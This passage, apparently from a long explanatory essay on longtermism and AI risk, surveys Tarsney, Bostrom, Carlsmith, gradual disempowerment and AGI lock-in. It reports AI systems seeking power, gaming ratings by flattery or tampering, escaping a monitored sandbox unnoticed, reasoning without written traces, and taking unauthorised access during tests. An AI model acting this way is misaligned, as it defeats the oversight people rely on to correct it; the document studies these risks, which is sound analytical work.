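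Tarsney compares two ways to spend $1 million. Public health programmes in poor countries would produce about 10,000 extra years of healthy life. Research on preventing pandemics would slightly raise the chance that an intelligent civilisation still exists in a thousand years. He assumes an increase of about 2 in 100 trillion, which is equivalent to assuming that all human labour over the next thousand years could reduce extinction risk by one percentage point.

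Later events can cancel this benefit in two ways. Another catastrophe might destroy the civilisation that the research had saved. Or, if humans had died out, another intelligent species might have evolved or arrived and taken their place, so that saving humans would have made less difference than it seemed. If such events happen at a constant yearly rate λ, the chance that none has happened after t years is

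e^(−λt)

The benefit therefore shrinks over time as if a discount rate applied, even though Tarsney counts future lives as equal to present ones.

Thornley's *Summary* of the paper reports how low λ must be for the pandemic research to do more good. If humanity eventually settles other stars, λ must be below about 0.000135 a year, so the effect must last more than about 7,400 years on average. Tarsney thinks the true rate is probably lower. If humanity stays on Earth and stops growing, λ must be below about 0.000000012 a year, so the effect must last more than about 83 million years on average. Tarsney thinks the true rate is probably higher in that case.

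Thorstad's 20% risk per century would give a λ of about 0.0022 per year, roughly 16 times too high to pass Tarsney's test even with space settlement. But Tarsney's λ covers only events more than a thousand years from now, so a dangerous present followed by a safer future would pass.

Tarsney's results depend heavily on his cautious numbers. If the research reduced the risk by one in 10 billion, and a civilisation confined to Earth eventually supported a hundred times as much value as today's, the case for longtermism would hold with a λ as high as 0.006. It therefore holds if civilisation expands and its later risks are fairly low, or if present spending can reduce risk much more than Tarsney assumes.

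Actions that affect who controls civilisation may also do better than average on this test. A regime that could make itself permanent would by definition survive later events, so preventing a bad one could have unusually lasting effects. Someone who doubts that any regime could last that long should give this point less weight.

### Tiny probabilities of vast value

The case becomes much stronger, and more suspicious, when Tarsney allows for uncertainty about his own models. Suppose we give a one in a thousand chance to the model in which humanity settles space and, within that model, a one in a thousand chance that λ is at most one in a million a year. Suppose we also give a one in a million chance that each star could support 10²⁵ lives at a time. According to Thornley, the pandemic research then has over 100 billion times the expected value of the health programmes. Almost all of that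 value depends on all three of these possibilities being true, which has a probability of about one in a trillion.

Many philosophers think expected value is a bad guide to choices that involve tiny chances of enormous payoffs. They imagine a mugger who has no weapon but promises an astronomical reward tomorrow to anyone who hands over their wallet today. However small the chance that the mugger is telling the truth, handing over the wallet has the higher expected value if the reward is large enough. Someone who always follows expected value can be led to do almost anything by a big enough promise.

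One reply is that the chances of affecting existential risk need not be tiny. Bostrom reported estimates of 10–20% for total existential risk this century, and the decisions of a government or a leading AI company might change that risk by whole percentage points. A single donor's effect is tiny, as a single vote's usually is, but if all donors declined to contribute for that reason, they would together pass up a large reduction in risk.

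This answers the worry about small contributions but not the worry about small chances that the future is vast. A billion donors acting together would still be relying on a one in a trillion chance if the enormous benefit came only from Tarsney's most extreme scenario. The argument is stronger when it relies on possibilities we would take seriously anyway, such as a long future on Earth or a moderate chance of settling space, even though the numbers are then much smaller.

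### Whether the arithmetic excuses harm

Torres, who also criticised Bostrom's definitions of existential risk, argues that this way of thinking can excuse harm to people alive today. If the future might contain 10⁵² lives, reducing the risk of extinction by one part in 10⁴³ would be worth as much as saving a billion people. Someone who believed that and cared only about the total number of lives could justify neglecting a famine, or even causing one, if they had even a very slight reason to think it made humanity safer.

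Most longtermists can reply that a large benefit does not make every way of achieving it permissible. Most moral views forbid killing innocent people for the sake of a better overall outcome, and anyone who holds such a view can still believe that protecting the future is very important. Strict utilitarians can't give that answer, but they can say that atrocities rarely make the world safer and that people who think they have found an exception are usually wrong. This is a good practical reason against committing atrocities, but it makes their wrongness depend on a prediction about their consequences.

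Neglect of people alive today is harder to rule out than violence, because money spent on the distant future can't also help people in need now. Thorstad observes that some people would consider it impermissible to divert resources from global poverty or racial injustice to the distant future. He thinks his model eases the conflict, since a high and continuing risk lowers the expected value of the future and so gives utilitarians more reason to help people alive today.

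### People who might never exist

The argument so far assumes that creating happy people is good. On a person-affecting view, an act is good only if it is good for someone, and people who would never otherwise exist gain nothing from being created. Extinction would then be bad for those who die, but not because it prevents future lives. In *Astronomical Waste*, Bostrom estimated the loss on this view at about 40 years of life for each of the 6 billion people then alive. That puts extinction roughly on the scale of world poverty or disease, so preventing it would be very important but would not take priority over everything else.

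In a well-known example on the other side, the philosopher Derek Parfit compared a war that kills 99% of humanity with one that kills everybody, and held that the second would be many times worse. On a person-affecting view that counts only deaths, it would be about 1% worse. But one can agree with Parfit without counting the lives of possible people. Extinction would also end art and science and leave every shared human project unfinished, and people alive now care about those things.

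Person-affecting views also have trouble with bad futures. Almost anything that changes the long run also changes who meets whom and when they have children, so within a few generations entirely different people are born. Bostrom notes that on these views, changing which people exist gives us no general moral reason to act. Taken strictly, these views give us no reason to prevent a cruel dictatorship a thousand years from now, since its victims would not otherwise exist. Many people therefore add that creating miserable lives is bad even though creating happy ones is not good. With that addition, a person-affecting view gives strong reasons to prevent a future full of suffering but little reason to fill the galaxies with happy people.

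### If only people alive now count

Bostrom noticed in 2003 that a person-affecting utilitarian might care about speed as well as safety, because advanced technology might arrive soon enough to extend the lives of people already living. In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (2026), he applies this to AI, comparing building superintelligence to risky surgery for an otherwise fatal disease, since about 170,000 people now die every day.

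His simplest model offers a choice between launching superintelligence now and never launching it. Without it, the average person has about 40 years left. With it, medicine might keep everyone as healthy as a 20-year-old, and at that age's death rate people would live about 1,400 years on average. If x is the chance that the launch kills everyone, launching increases life expectancy when

(1 − x) × 1,400 > 40

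which is true for any x below about 97%. Much depends on the 1,400 years. If superintelligence added only 20 years to the average life, the highest acceptable risk would be about 33%.

We could also wait while researchers make the technology safer. Suppose the risk starts at p₀ and falls at a continuous rate k, while people die at a rate of m₀ a year before launch and m₁ afterwards. Bostrom shows that the best time to launch is after

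t = (1/k) × ln[p₀(k + m₀)/(m₀ − m₁)]

years, or immediately if this is negative. If the risk starts at 50% and falls by a fifth each year, the best delay is about 7 years. If it starts at 20% and falls by only 5% a year, it is best to launch at once, because waiting costs more lives than it saves. Very fast progress also favours a short delay, since the risk soon becomes small.

Bostrom also finds that valuing later years of life less usually favours a longer wait, but can favour a shorter one if life after launch would be much better than life now. Giving priority to the worst off favours an earlier launch, because the old and the sick have the least time to wait. He expects safety research to speed up once researchers can study the system they plan to deploy. He therefore suggests moving quickly until such a system exists and then pausing, often for months or a few years, before deploying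 it fully. A badly designed pause could do harm, for example by shifting development to military projects or less careful countries.

The mathematical statistician Haggstrom, in *Full speed ahead*, reads the paper as a case for accelerating AI and calls that position abhorrent in present circumstances. Bostrom says the risk in the simplest model could also stand for the share of the population expected to die. The same arithmetic would then favour a launch certain to kill 96% of people, as long as the survivors lived for 1,400 years. Most people would reject that trade, which suggests that average life expectancy leaves out something important even when only existing people count.

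Bostrom presents this as only part of the answer. In his preface to the online version of *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, he says that he set aside the question of how to minimise existential risk, and that other factors matter to the overall decision. A reply in the LessWrong discussion of the paper defends the person-affecting stance as one part of a more complex ethical view, and accepts that people also want other things, such as for the world not to end.

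The weight given to that stance makes a large practical difference. In the example where the risk starts at 50% and falls by a fifth each year, the best time to launch under Bostrom's formula is when there is still about a 10% chance of killing everyone. Another year of work would reduce that chance by about 2 percentage points. That reduction isn't worth the wait for someone who counts only the lifespans of existing people, but it would justify a delay of about 100 million years for someone who counts all possible future people and values resources linearly.

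## How humanity could lose control to AI systems

The best launch date in Bostrom's model depends on the chance that superintelligence kills everyone, a number he assumes. To estimate that chance, we need an account of how things would go wrong. In an AI takeover, systems with goals nobody intended gain power that humans can't take back. In gradual disempowerment, people lose influence as AI replaces them, without anyone seizing power. Humans might also use AI to seize power from other humans, or choose to hand power to AI, but in those cases somebody wants the transfer.

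### How a takeover could happen

Carlsmith (2021), in *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?*, gives a detailed argument for taking the possibility of a takeover seriously. He considers AI systems that make and carry out plans, understand how power would help those plans, and outperform the best humans at tasks that confer power, such as scientific research, military strategy or persuasion. Such a system need not be a superintelligence, since it could be worse than people at many other things. Nor does it have to be conscious or hostile, as Sienicki and Sienicki (2026) point out in *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?*

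The problem starts in training, where developers search for a system that scores well on some measure of its behaviour rather than writing its goals directly. A system can score well for the wrong reasons. Suppose a company trains an AI adviser to get high ratings from customers. The adviser might acquire the goal of giving good advice or of getting high ratings, and either would lead to much the same behaviour during training. An adviser with the second goal would behave differently once it found an easier way to raise its ratings, such as flattering customers or tampering with the records.

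Almost any long-term goal is easier to achieve with more money, more computing power and less interference, and a system usually can't achieve its goal after someone has switched it off. Systems with very different final goals therefore have reasons to pursue the same intermediate ones, a pattern known as instrumental convergence. The adviser would have a reason to gain power over the people who could correct it, even though nobody trained it to want power. Carlsmith compares this with a nuclear accident, where contamination is hard to clean up but doesn't try to spread or to stop the people cleaning it up, as a capable system with the wrong goals might.

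AI systems might take control from humanity without violence. A system could earn money by selling useful services, pay people to work for it, influence politics or develop new technology. Its many copies might also coordinate better than any group of humans. Each gain would make the next one easier and the process harder for humans to reverse.

Carlsmith doesn't think such a system would necessarily succeed. He finds it plausible that AI systems will do increasingly serious harm that people still manage to contain, and that the worst failures will lead to product recalls, new laws or international agreements. Accidents led the United States to use less nuclear power, and ethical objections have kept people from cloning humans.

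AI capabilities might rise too fast for anyone to learn from early failures, particularly if AI systems do the AI research. Safe systems might also cost more or be less capable than risky ones, which would put careful developers at a disadvantage. And a system with long-term goals might behave well for years after its release, because it would gain nothing from a rebellion that humans could still defeat.

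### Carlsmith's premises and their probabilities

Carlsmith turns this account into six premises about the period up to 2070:

1. It becomes possible and affordable to build AI systems of this kind.
2. There are strong incentives to build them.
3. It is much harder to build systems that would not seek power in unintended ways than to build systems that would, but that still look attractive enough to deploy.
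4. Some deployed systems do seek power in unintended ways, and together they cause more than $1 trillion of damage.
5. This power-seeking grows until it permanently disempowers nearly all of humanity.
6. That disempowerment is an existential catastrophe.

He gives each premise a probability, assuming all the earlier ones are true. Multiplying these conditional probabilities gives the chance that all six are true.

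| Premise | Probability if the earlier ones are true | Running total |
|---|---|---|
| Such systems are feasible | 65% | 65% |
| Incentives are strong | 80% | 52% |
| Safe systems are much harder to build | 40% | 21% |
| Power-seeking does great damage | 65% | 14% |
| Humans permanently lose power | 40% | 5.4% |
| The loss is an existential catastrophe | 95% | 5.1% |

The result is about 5%. By May 2022 Carlsmith had raised his overall estimate to more than 10%.

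Small disagreements about the premises lead to large disagreements about the total. When Carlsmith tried low and high figures for each premise, the total ranged from about 1% to about 40%. If we keep his other figures but assume an 80% chance each that safe systems are much harder to build, that the damage is great and that the loss of power is permanent, the total rises to 25%. Someone who is already sure that such systems are coming and that companies want to build them, but accepts the rest of his figures, would get about 10%.

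Breaking an argument into steps can also bias the estimate. People are reluctant to give any premise a very high probability, so adding premises tends to lower the overall probability. They also find it hard to imagine that the earlier premises have come true. In a world where AI systems had already done a trillion dollars of damage, for example, many safeguards would have failed, so further failures would be more likely than they seem now. As a check, Carlsmith compressed the argument into three premises and again got about 5% (65% × 35% × 20%), though he admits he was used to thinking in terms of the original six.

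A takeover could also happen if one of the premises were false. For instance, someone might build a dangerous system out of curiosity even if the incentives were weak. Carlsmith would add a percentage point or two to his estimate for such cases. But he also suspects that specific visions of the future like this one are usually wrong, and he notes that most people he discusses the subject with were already worried about it.

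### A shorter argument for a stronger conclusion

Another philosopher has since argued that AI will permanently disempower humanity by 2100. The argument has five steps:

1. Humanity will be able to build AI capable of disempowering it.
2. If humanity can build such AI, it will.
3. At least one such AI will be misaligned.
4. At least one misaligned AI of this kind will try to disempower humanity.
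5. It will succeed.

Success follows almost by definition, because "capable" here means that the AI would succeed if it tried. The argument therefore depends heavily on the claim that humanity will be able to build an AI that powerful.

The risk also grows with the number of developers. As computing power becomes cheaper and ideas spread, many companies, states and eventually small groups might be able to build such a system, and each would have to get its system's goals right. If 20 developers each had an independent 95% chance of doing so, the chance that all succeeded would be 0.95²⁰, or about 36%.

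In practice their chances would not be independent, because a safety method that worked for one developer might work for the rest. The first well-behaved systems might also help people detect and contain later ones. An AI that could defeat humanity today might not be able to if other AIs were defending it, so the number of misaligned systems matters less than their strength compared with everything that would oppose them.

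### How people could lose influence without a takeover

*Gradual Disempowerment* (2025), by the AI researcher Jan Kulveit and colleagues, describes how humans could lose control of civilisation even if no AI system tried to seize power and AI improved only in small steps. Institutions serve people partly because they need them. Firms need workers and customers, and governments need taxpayers, officials, soldiers and a population that mostly obeys the law. This gives people leverage. Workers can strike, taxpayers can demand a say in how the government spends their money, and soldiers can refuse to fire on a crowd. If AI can do what these people do, but better or more cheaply, they lose that leverage.

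A firm that replaces its staff with AI can undercut one that doesn't, so even an owner who would rather employ people may have to automate. Wages then make up a smaller share of income, and firms have less reason to make what ordinary people want. Suppose an economy produces 100 units of goods and workers earn 60 of them. With AI it produces 1,000 units, and the same people receive 100. They are richer, but their share of spending has fallen from 60% to 10%, so most production now serves someone or something else.

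People in that position have lost power relative to the rest of the economy, though not in absolute terms. The process could go further. *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (2025) describes a path in which people lose their jobs to AI and can no longer afford what they need to survive.

Governments now rely heavily on taxing what people earn and spend. If most revenue came from AI companies instead, rulers would have less reason to keep their citizens healthy, educated and content. Countries that live on oil money are a partial comparison, since some of their governments have been able to ignore the public. AI could also do the work of officials, police and soldiers, so a government would no longer need many people willing to carry out its orders. This would make it easier for a small group to seize power, but citizens would lose leverage even if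 no one tried to.

Culture depends on people too, because they write books, argue about politics and keep each other company. If AI systems produced most of what people read and watched, and became many people's closest companions, ideas could spread because they suited AI systems or held users' attention, even if they didn't serve human interests. People might come to accept arrangements that earlier generations would have fought.

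Changes in one area would make changes in the others harder to resist. An industry that produced most of a country's income could spend heavily on lobbying, and a government that relied on it for revenue and defence would have little reason to restrain it. AI-written news could make these changes seem normal. People without jobs would have less money and fewer ways to organise against them, and a country that kept slower human decision-makers might fall behind its rivals.

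This process could happen even if every AI system did exactly what its user asked, so making AI obedient would not be enough to prevent it. It could also happen quickly. In *The Risk of Gradual Disempowerment from AI*, the blogger Zvi points out that "gradual" may still mean only a few years.

### Whether law and property could keep people in charge

People can keep their rights without being economically useful. Pensioners supply little labour, yet they live on savings, investments and state pensions, and they vote. Humanity might retire in the same way. People would own the companies and data centres, collect the profits and elect governments, while AI did the work.

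Those who fear gradual disempowerment answer that property and votes are worth only as much as the institutions that enforce them. Pensioners live among working people who expect to grow old themselves and whose labour keeps the courts and police running. In a fully automated economy, AI would run the courts and police, which would no longer need human labour. Owners who can't tell what their managers are doing also have little control, as do voters who can't judge an AI's policies. Many people own almost nothing, so they would depend on others to share.

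The example of oil partly supports the more hopeful side. Norway was already a stable democracy when it found oil, and it has remained one. Laws and habits that people establish while they have bargaining power can survive after that power fades, at least for decades. Sienicki and Sienicki argue that people who delegate authority to AI have not lost control if they can still overrule it, replace it, and change the institutions that gave it authority. On this view, whether gradual disempowerment becomes permanent depends on whether people protect those options before they need them. Kulveit and colleagues recommend measuring and strengthening human influence and limiting that of AI, but they expect this to take international coordination and extensive regulation.

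*Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) criticises such scenarios for assuming uninterrupted technological progress. If that progress caused mass unemployment, the resulting political upheaval might be enough to stop further progress. That could give people a chance to regain control, though an upheaval on that scale might itself be a disaster.

### What the evidence showed by late 2026

Both routes depend on future events, so present evidence can address only some of the steps. *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* (Uuk, Koivula and colleagues, 2026) examined 19 studies of eight properties that could help an AI system escape human control, such as strategic deception, self-preservation and the ability to copy itself. Three raters judged whether each study measured the property it was meant to, covered all of that property, and gave results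 that would hold in the real world.

They concluded that loss of control was "weakly plausible", a grade for the evidence rather than a probability, meaning that some evidence supports the concern but has significant weaknesses. Strategic deception had the broadest support, from several independent experiments, though it was unclear whether the models were pursuing a goal or only repeating patterns prompted by an artificial set-up. The evidence on self-copying conflicted, and the evidence on self-awareness leaned towards models not understanding their own situation.

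No study in the review gave strong evidence that its results would hold in the real world. This may be unavoidable for the most dangerous abilities, since a fully realistic test could itself be dangerous. The review covers only systems available up to mid-2025, which developers have since surpassed, and leaves out gradual loss of control.

To notice when an AI system misbehaves, companies often use another AI to check its actions and the reasoning it writes down as it works. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) reports in *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) that several of the properties that make this monitoring possible are weakening. In the technical paper behind that report, *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (2026), Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues add that some are weakening faster than they had expected.

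A model that can solve hard problems without writing anything down gives a monitor less to read. 凤凰网科技's *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026), a Chinese news report on AISI's findings, reports that, without written working, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra solved mathematical problems that would take a strong competition student about 40 minutes. Earlier models were limited to problems that would take the student about six minutes.

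AISI also asked models to break out of a simulated restricted environment while a monitor watched only their actions. In the environment with the weakest protection, Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 escaped unnoticed in 45% of the runs in which it tried, compared with less than 15% for earlier models. It refused to try in 64% of runs, so it escaped unnoticed in about 16% of runs overall. The version tested was an early one with its safeguards turned off, and the monitor caught nearly all the escapes that required the most complex actions. The experiment measured what models can do when asked to escape, not how often they would try on their own. The unnoticed escapes matter to Carlsmith's argument mainly because people can correct only the failures they notice.

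Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) covers four cases in which its models, without being asked to, gained unauthorised access to other organisations' systems during security tests. The models had been told they were in a simulation. Anthropic concluded that they had dismissed evidence that the systems were real and had pursued their tasks recklessly, but it found no attempt to hide what they had done. A search of about 481 million transcripts found no other case as serious. Taking forbidden access because it helps with a task is a small example of instrumental convergence, but it is far from seeking lasting power over people.

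In August 2026, Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) argued that the risk of catastrophe from the company's models was low. The company considered it very unlikely that its tests had missed severe misalignment affecting its models' behaviour everywhere. It acknowledged that models might recognise tests more often than it believed, and that dangerous abilities or tendencies might appear suddenly as models grew.

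In October, METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, published an outside assessment, *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026). The reviewers agreed that the risk was probably low, but mainly because the models weren't capable enough to cause a catastrophe. They gave less credit to safeguards and training, and called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment". They also doubted that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk if there were one. Their review relied only on Anthropic's report. Anthropic could have vetoed publication but removed nothing.

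If the main protection is that models can't yet do enough harm, that protection will weaken as they improve. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (November 2026), METR again agreed that the catastrophic risk from the July models was low, but found it plausible that those models had already crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold for automated research.

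### How likely researchers think it is

Automated research is also central to the estimates of Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher who joined OpenAI's nonprofit board in September 2026. Once AI can do all the work of improving AI, better systems would do more and better research, which would produce still better systems. Christiano thinks that six months of this might bring more progress in algorithms than the previous nine years or so, and that the result would be superintelligence. Companies also train their AI agents to get as much reward as possible, which might lead the agents to seek power and hide what they have done.

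In *Personal statement on joining the OpenAI board*, Christiano (2026) estimates the risk of a catastrophic and irreversible loss of control at 4% over the next year and 15% over the next three years. Together, these figures imply an average risk of about 6% a year in the second and third years. He presents them as a rough statement of his beliefs, not the output of a model.

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which Yudkowsky co-founded, is much more pessimistic. MIRI's *The Problem* (2024) argues that we should expect human extinction if researchers build superintelligence with anything like current methods. It also quotes two estimates from Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of the neural networks behind modern AI.

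| Who | Estimate | Of what | By when |
|---|---|---|---|
| Carlsmith, 2021 | About 5% | Existential catastrophe from power-seeking AI | 2070 |
| Carlsmith, 2022 | More than 10% | The same | 2070 |
| Hinton | 10% | AI wipes out humanity | Within 20 years |
| Hinton, 2024 | More than 50% | The "existential threat" from AI | No date given |
| Christiano, 2026 | 4% | Catastrophic, irreversible loss of control | Within a year |
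| Christiano, 2026 | 15% | The same | Within three years |

We can't average these figures, because they concern different events over different periods. MIRI's prediction applies only if someone builds superintelligence with methods like today's, whereas Carlsmith's figures include the chance that nobody builds a dangerous system. None of them is an estimate of the risk of gradual disempowerment.

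### The sceptics' case

Progress may be slower than the most alarming forecasts assume. MIRI points to AlphaGo Zero, a program that went from knowing nothing about Go to playing better than any human in three days, but a program can play millions of games of Go against itself, with the result of each known immediately. Scientific research often requires laboratories, workers and physical experiments, as Carlsmith notes, and these take time however clever the researcher is. Christiano thinks that fully automating AI research could take from several months to several years, and that a shortage of computing power or diminishing returns might then prevent rapid growth.

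Slower AI progress would make a takeover less likely by giving people more time to learn from failures, but it would not help much if nobody used that time to solve the underlying problem. It would also do less to prevent gradual disempowerment, which requires no sudden leap in capabilities.

AI systems might also not seek power at all. Power would help most people achieve their goals, yet few people try to take over the world. Human motives are a mixture of habits, attachments and scruples, and the motives of AI systems might be equally mixed. A system with modest or short-term goals would also gain little from a risky bid for power. Carlsmith can accept all this for most systems, because his argument requires only some deployed systems to seek power. But those systems would have to overcome both humans and the other AI systems, which is partly why he gives permanent disempowerment only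 a 40% chance even if they cause a trillion dollars of damage.

The evidence is also weakest for that step from serious harm to total loss. Sienicki and Sienicki argue that evidence for one step toward catastrophe does not automatically support the whole path. Someone who predicts extinction, for example, has to explain why people around the world, living in very different circumstances, would all fail to adapt.

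*Reframing AI Loss of Control* (Chin, Chiodo and colleagues, 2026) argues that the debate rests on an unclear idea of control. It defines control as the ability to set plausibly attainable goals and reliably achieve them. Controlling a particular thing isn't enough to have control in this sense, since a farmer with a great harvest still goes hungry if he can't cook. It may not be necessary either, because people might keep control of what they care about without directly controlling AI.

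On this account, being in control has four requirements. People must be able to set and change their goals. They need some way to observe what is happening, decide what to do and act on the decision. They need enough capacity to deal with whatever gets in the way, and the parts of their organisation must work towards compatible goals. AI could undermine any of these without gaining control itself. For example, a government would lose control if so many AI-generated falsehoods circulated that it could not tell which reports were true.

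This makes losing control more ordinary than a takeover. Chin and colleagues argue that loss of control comes in degrees, that AI far below superintelligence can cause it, and that people were losing control in this sense long before modern AI. People can also lose control at one level and keep it at another. A city might lose control of an automated traffic system but keep the power to replace it. Humanity could lose control of many such systems and still steer its long-run future, as long as people could still choose new goals for their civilisation and act on them.

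## How a loss of control could become permanent

A loss of control is an existential catastrophe only if the damage lasts. Sienicki and Sienicki therefore hold that anyone who predicts permanent disempowerment must explain why nobody could realistically restore human influence. History suggests that this is hard to explain. A government with a 1% chance of falling each year lasts about a century on average. To have a 90% chance of surviving for a million years, it would have to cut that yearly chance to about one in ten million and keep it there.

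### Why past regimes ended

Rulers die, and their successors often want different things. The economist Bryan Caplan considers this by far the biggest source of ideological change in the Soviet Union and communist China. Rulers' deaths may matter less elsewhere, since an analysis by Anders Sandberg suggests that the average dictator would stay in power only four years longer if nobody aged. Forethought's *AGI and Lock-in* (2023), by Lukas Finnveden, Jess Riedel and Carl Shulman, cites both Caplan and Sandberg in its account of why governments have not lasted.

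Foreigners have ended many other regimes. Hitler's "Thousand-Year Reich" fell after 12 years, when it lost a world war, and Spanish conquistadors and their local allies overthrew the Aztec Empire when it was about a century old. Foreign countries can also weaken a regime by example. Caplan argues that Soviet party members lost faith in communism because they could see that people elsewhere were richer and happier.

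Revolts succeed when soldiers and police change sides or stand aside, or when the rebels are strong enough to defeat them. New technology can also change what people value. Farming led large groups to live close together, which favoured hierarchy, and the printing press helped Protestantism spread.

Finnveden and his co-authors argue that artificial general intelligence (AGI) could remove all these causes. By AGI they mean AI that can do every task at least as well and as cheaply as any particular human. With it, people could store complex values without losing any detail, build institutions of AI systems that act on those values, and give such an institution enough power to stop anyone from disrupting it. They claim only that this would be feasible.

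### Storing values exactly

Constitutions and scriptures have lasted for centuries because people can copy a text unchanged, but a text doesn't settle questions its writers never considered. Nobody can now find out what the Bible's writers would have thought about the dilemmas modern technology creates. With AGI, people could store a mind and consult it instead. This might be a working digital copy of a human brain, or an AI that had spent a long time learning what an institution's founders meant and how they would decide difficult cases. In Forethought's *Persistent Path-Dependence* (2025), the philosopher William MacAskill compares this to summoning the ghosts of Madison and Hamilton to interpret the US Constitution.

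A digital file can still decay, because radiation and faulty hardware occasionally flip a bit from 0 to 1 or back. The remedy is to keep several copies and regularly reset each bit to whatever the majority of copies show. Suppose the file has 10¹⁵ bits, or 125 terabytes, and each stored bit has a 1.5 in 100 billion chance of flipping on any given day. A computer repairs the file once a day. With five copies, the repair goes wrong only if three copies of the same bit flip on the same day. There are ten ways to pick three copies out of five, so the daily chance for each bit is about

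10 × (1.5 × 10⁻¹¹)³ ≈ 3.4 × 10⁻³²

A trillion years contains 3.65 × 10¹⁴ days. Over that time, the expected number of corrupted bits in the whole file is

3.4 × 10⁻³² × 10¹⁵ × 3.65 × 10¹⁴ ≈ 0.01

| Copies | Flips on one day that corrupt a bit | Expected corrupted bits after a trillion years |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | Nothing readable is left, since each bit flips about 5,500 times |
| 3 | 2 | About 250 million |
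| 5 | 3 | About 0.01 |
| 7 | 4 | Less than one in a trillion |

Each extra pair of copies of a file cuts the errors by a factor of about 20 billion. Similar methods protect calculations by repeating each part on different hardware. Keeping the risk of error constant takes about w × log(w) operations for a calculation that would otherwise take w. Extending a calculation from 10¹² steps to 10¹⁸ would therefore require only about 50% more hardware per step.

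All this assumes that the copies fail independently. An earthquake could destroy every copy in one building, so an institution would keep them far apart. Distance would not protect against a software fault or an attacker that changes all the copies in the same way, because the majority vote would preserve the error. If such an event had a one in a billion chance of happening each year, it would probably not happen in a million years, but we should expect about 1,000 in a trillion years, however many copies there were. Someone would also have to replace worn-out hardware throughout that time.

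### AI systems that carry the values out

Human officials have their own ambitions, which makes them unreliable at carrying out a founder's wishes. AI systems might be more reliable if their designers could give them the intended goals, but nobody yet knows how to do that dependably. Finnveden and colleagues think that an institution seeking lock-in would face a fairly easy version of this problem. It would need only human-level AI, and it could use slow and expensive safety methods because it could ban faster rivals. The AI's values would not have to match the founders' exactly, because founders might prefer an AI that roughly shared their views to many generations of human successors who might not.

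Even an AI that started with the right goals might not keep them. Error correction prevents accidental damage to stored data, but an AI that works properly still changes because it has to learn about the world. Human values seem closely tied to habits and ways of thinking that experience changes. If AI values are similar, new knowledge might sometimes change them too.

An institution could guard against this by keeping an untouched copy of the original mind and running it whenever a hard decision arose. Several copies could hear the evidence in different orders, discuss it and vote. The institution could reset the AI systems that did routine work to a tested state after each task, while supervisors who knew less about the details checked that they did nothing disastrous. If the copies could not agree, or if an earlier version of an AI strongly rejected its later conclusions, the institution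 could choose a safe option and forbid further thought about the subject. In the extreme case, it could halt philosophy, technology and social change, leaving its AI systems with little to learn.

Finnveden and his co-authors are least certain about this part of their argument, since they can't identify and exclude every possible source of drift. They are most confident about a society that lasts for millions of years on Earth, because it could stagnate and still survive.

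Some expect that if people can't align AI with their goals, misaligned AI will probably end up ruling the world. Such an AI might also fail to keep its own goals fixed, but the loss of human control could still be permanent. People would regain control only if the AI's new goals happened to include giving power back, or if the AI became too weak to keep it.

### Enough power to prevent disruption

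The third part of the argument concerns an institution that already has uncontested military and economic dominance. It would have no foreign rivals, and with AI in place of soldiers, police and officials, it would not need to fear a strike or mutiny. A new technology would also be unlikely to give a powerless group enough of an advantage to overthrow it.

The institution could also watch everybody. In 2022, computing power roughly equal to a human brain's could be rented for about $10 an hour. At that price, one AI guard for each of 8 billion people would cost about $700 trillion a year, several times world output. But the price of computing has fallen by a factor of 6 to 300 per decade. A hundredfold fall would reduce the cost to $7 trillion a year, and an economy run by AGI could be much richer than today's.

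A dominant institution may not need constant surveillance to keep control. It would mainly have to stop anyone else from acquiring powerful weapons or leaving to build a rival civilisation in space. It might tolerate free speech, and it could let people vote on anything its founding values left open.

Ord puts the risk of a natural disaster severe enough to destroy human civilisation at 1 in 10,000 per century, which adds up to about one expected disaster over a million years. An AI civilisation might survive most such disasters. Asteroids and supervolcanoes do much of their worldwide damage by filling the air with dust that blocks sunlight, which would matter little to machines that ran on nuclear power. The institution would have to move into space to outlast the Earth.

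Finnveden and his co-authors think the most likely way for an otherwise stable society to end is by meeting aliens who are already stronger. Leaving aliens aside, they think it more likely than not that a society could stay stable for a trillion years.

### How temporary power could become permanent

MacAskill accepts this argument but prefers the term "persistent path-dependence", meaning an effect that could easily not have happened, lasts for a meaningful fraction of civilisation's lifetime, and predictably changes how good the future is. He prefers it because "lock-in" suggests that nobody can leave a situation, and he also wants to include rulers who could change their minds at any time but never do.

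AI could help a ruler keep control permanently. Concentrated power would remove the competition that now forces governments to change, and a world dictator would never have to listen to an opposing argument. A ruler with a very long life would also avoid the problem of succession. MacAskill imagines Stalin uploading his mind, or training an AI to imitate it, and filling the Politburo, the police and the army with copies.

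People could also design the minds that came after them. A dictator could create people who sincerely approved of the regime, and would then have no need to spy on them. Even in a free society, moral progress could stop if each generation chose the next one's values. The physicist Max Planck suggested that science advances mainly because older scientists die and people with better ideas replace them, and moral progress may work the same way.

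Finally, people might alter their own minds. A religious believer could make their faith immune to evidence, or a party member could make their loyalty irrevocable to prove that it was real. Some of these changes would also remove any motive to reverse them, as when someone chooses to obey a teacher and to go on wanting to obey.

A regime would not need all these technologies at the start. It might be secure for ten years, use that time to secure the next 20, and use those to secure the next 40. MacAskill calls this "lock-in escape velocity". Whether it works depends on how quickly the risk of losing power falls. If each period is twice as long as the one before, 17 of them cover about 1.3 million years. With a 10% risk in every period, the regime would have only about a 17% chance of surviving all 17. If the risk started at 10% and halved each period, the chance would be about 81%. A regime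 therefore has to become steadily better at holding power.

MacAskill expects events this century to remove about a third of the uncertainty (measured as variance) about how good the future will be. He attributes most of that reduction to causes other than extinction or an AI takeover. The timing depends largely on AI. In Forethought's *The trajectory of the future could soon get set in stone*, he puts the chance that AI will set off an explosive acceleration of progress within ten years at more than one in three.

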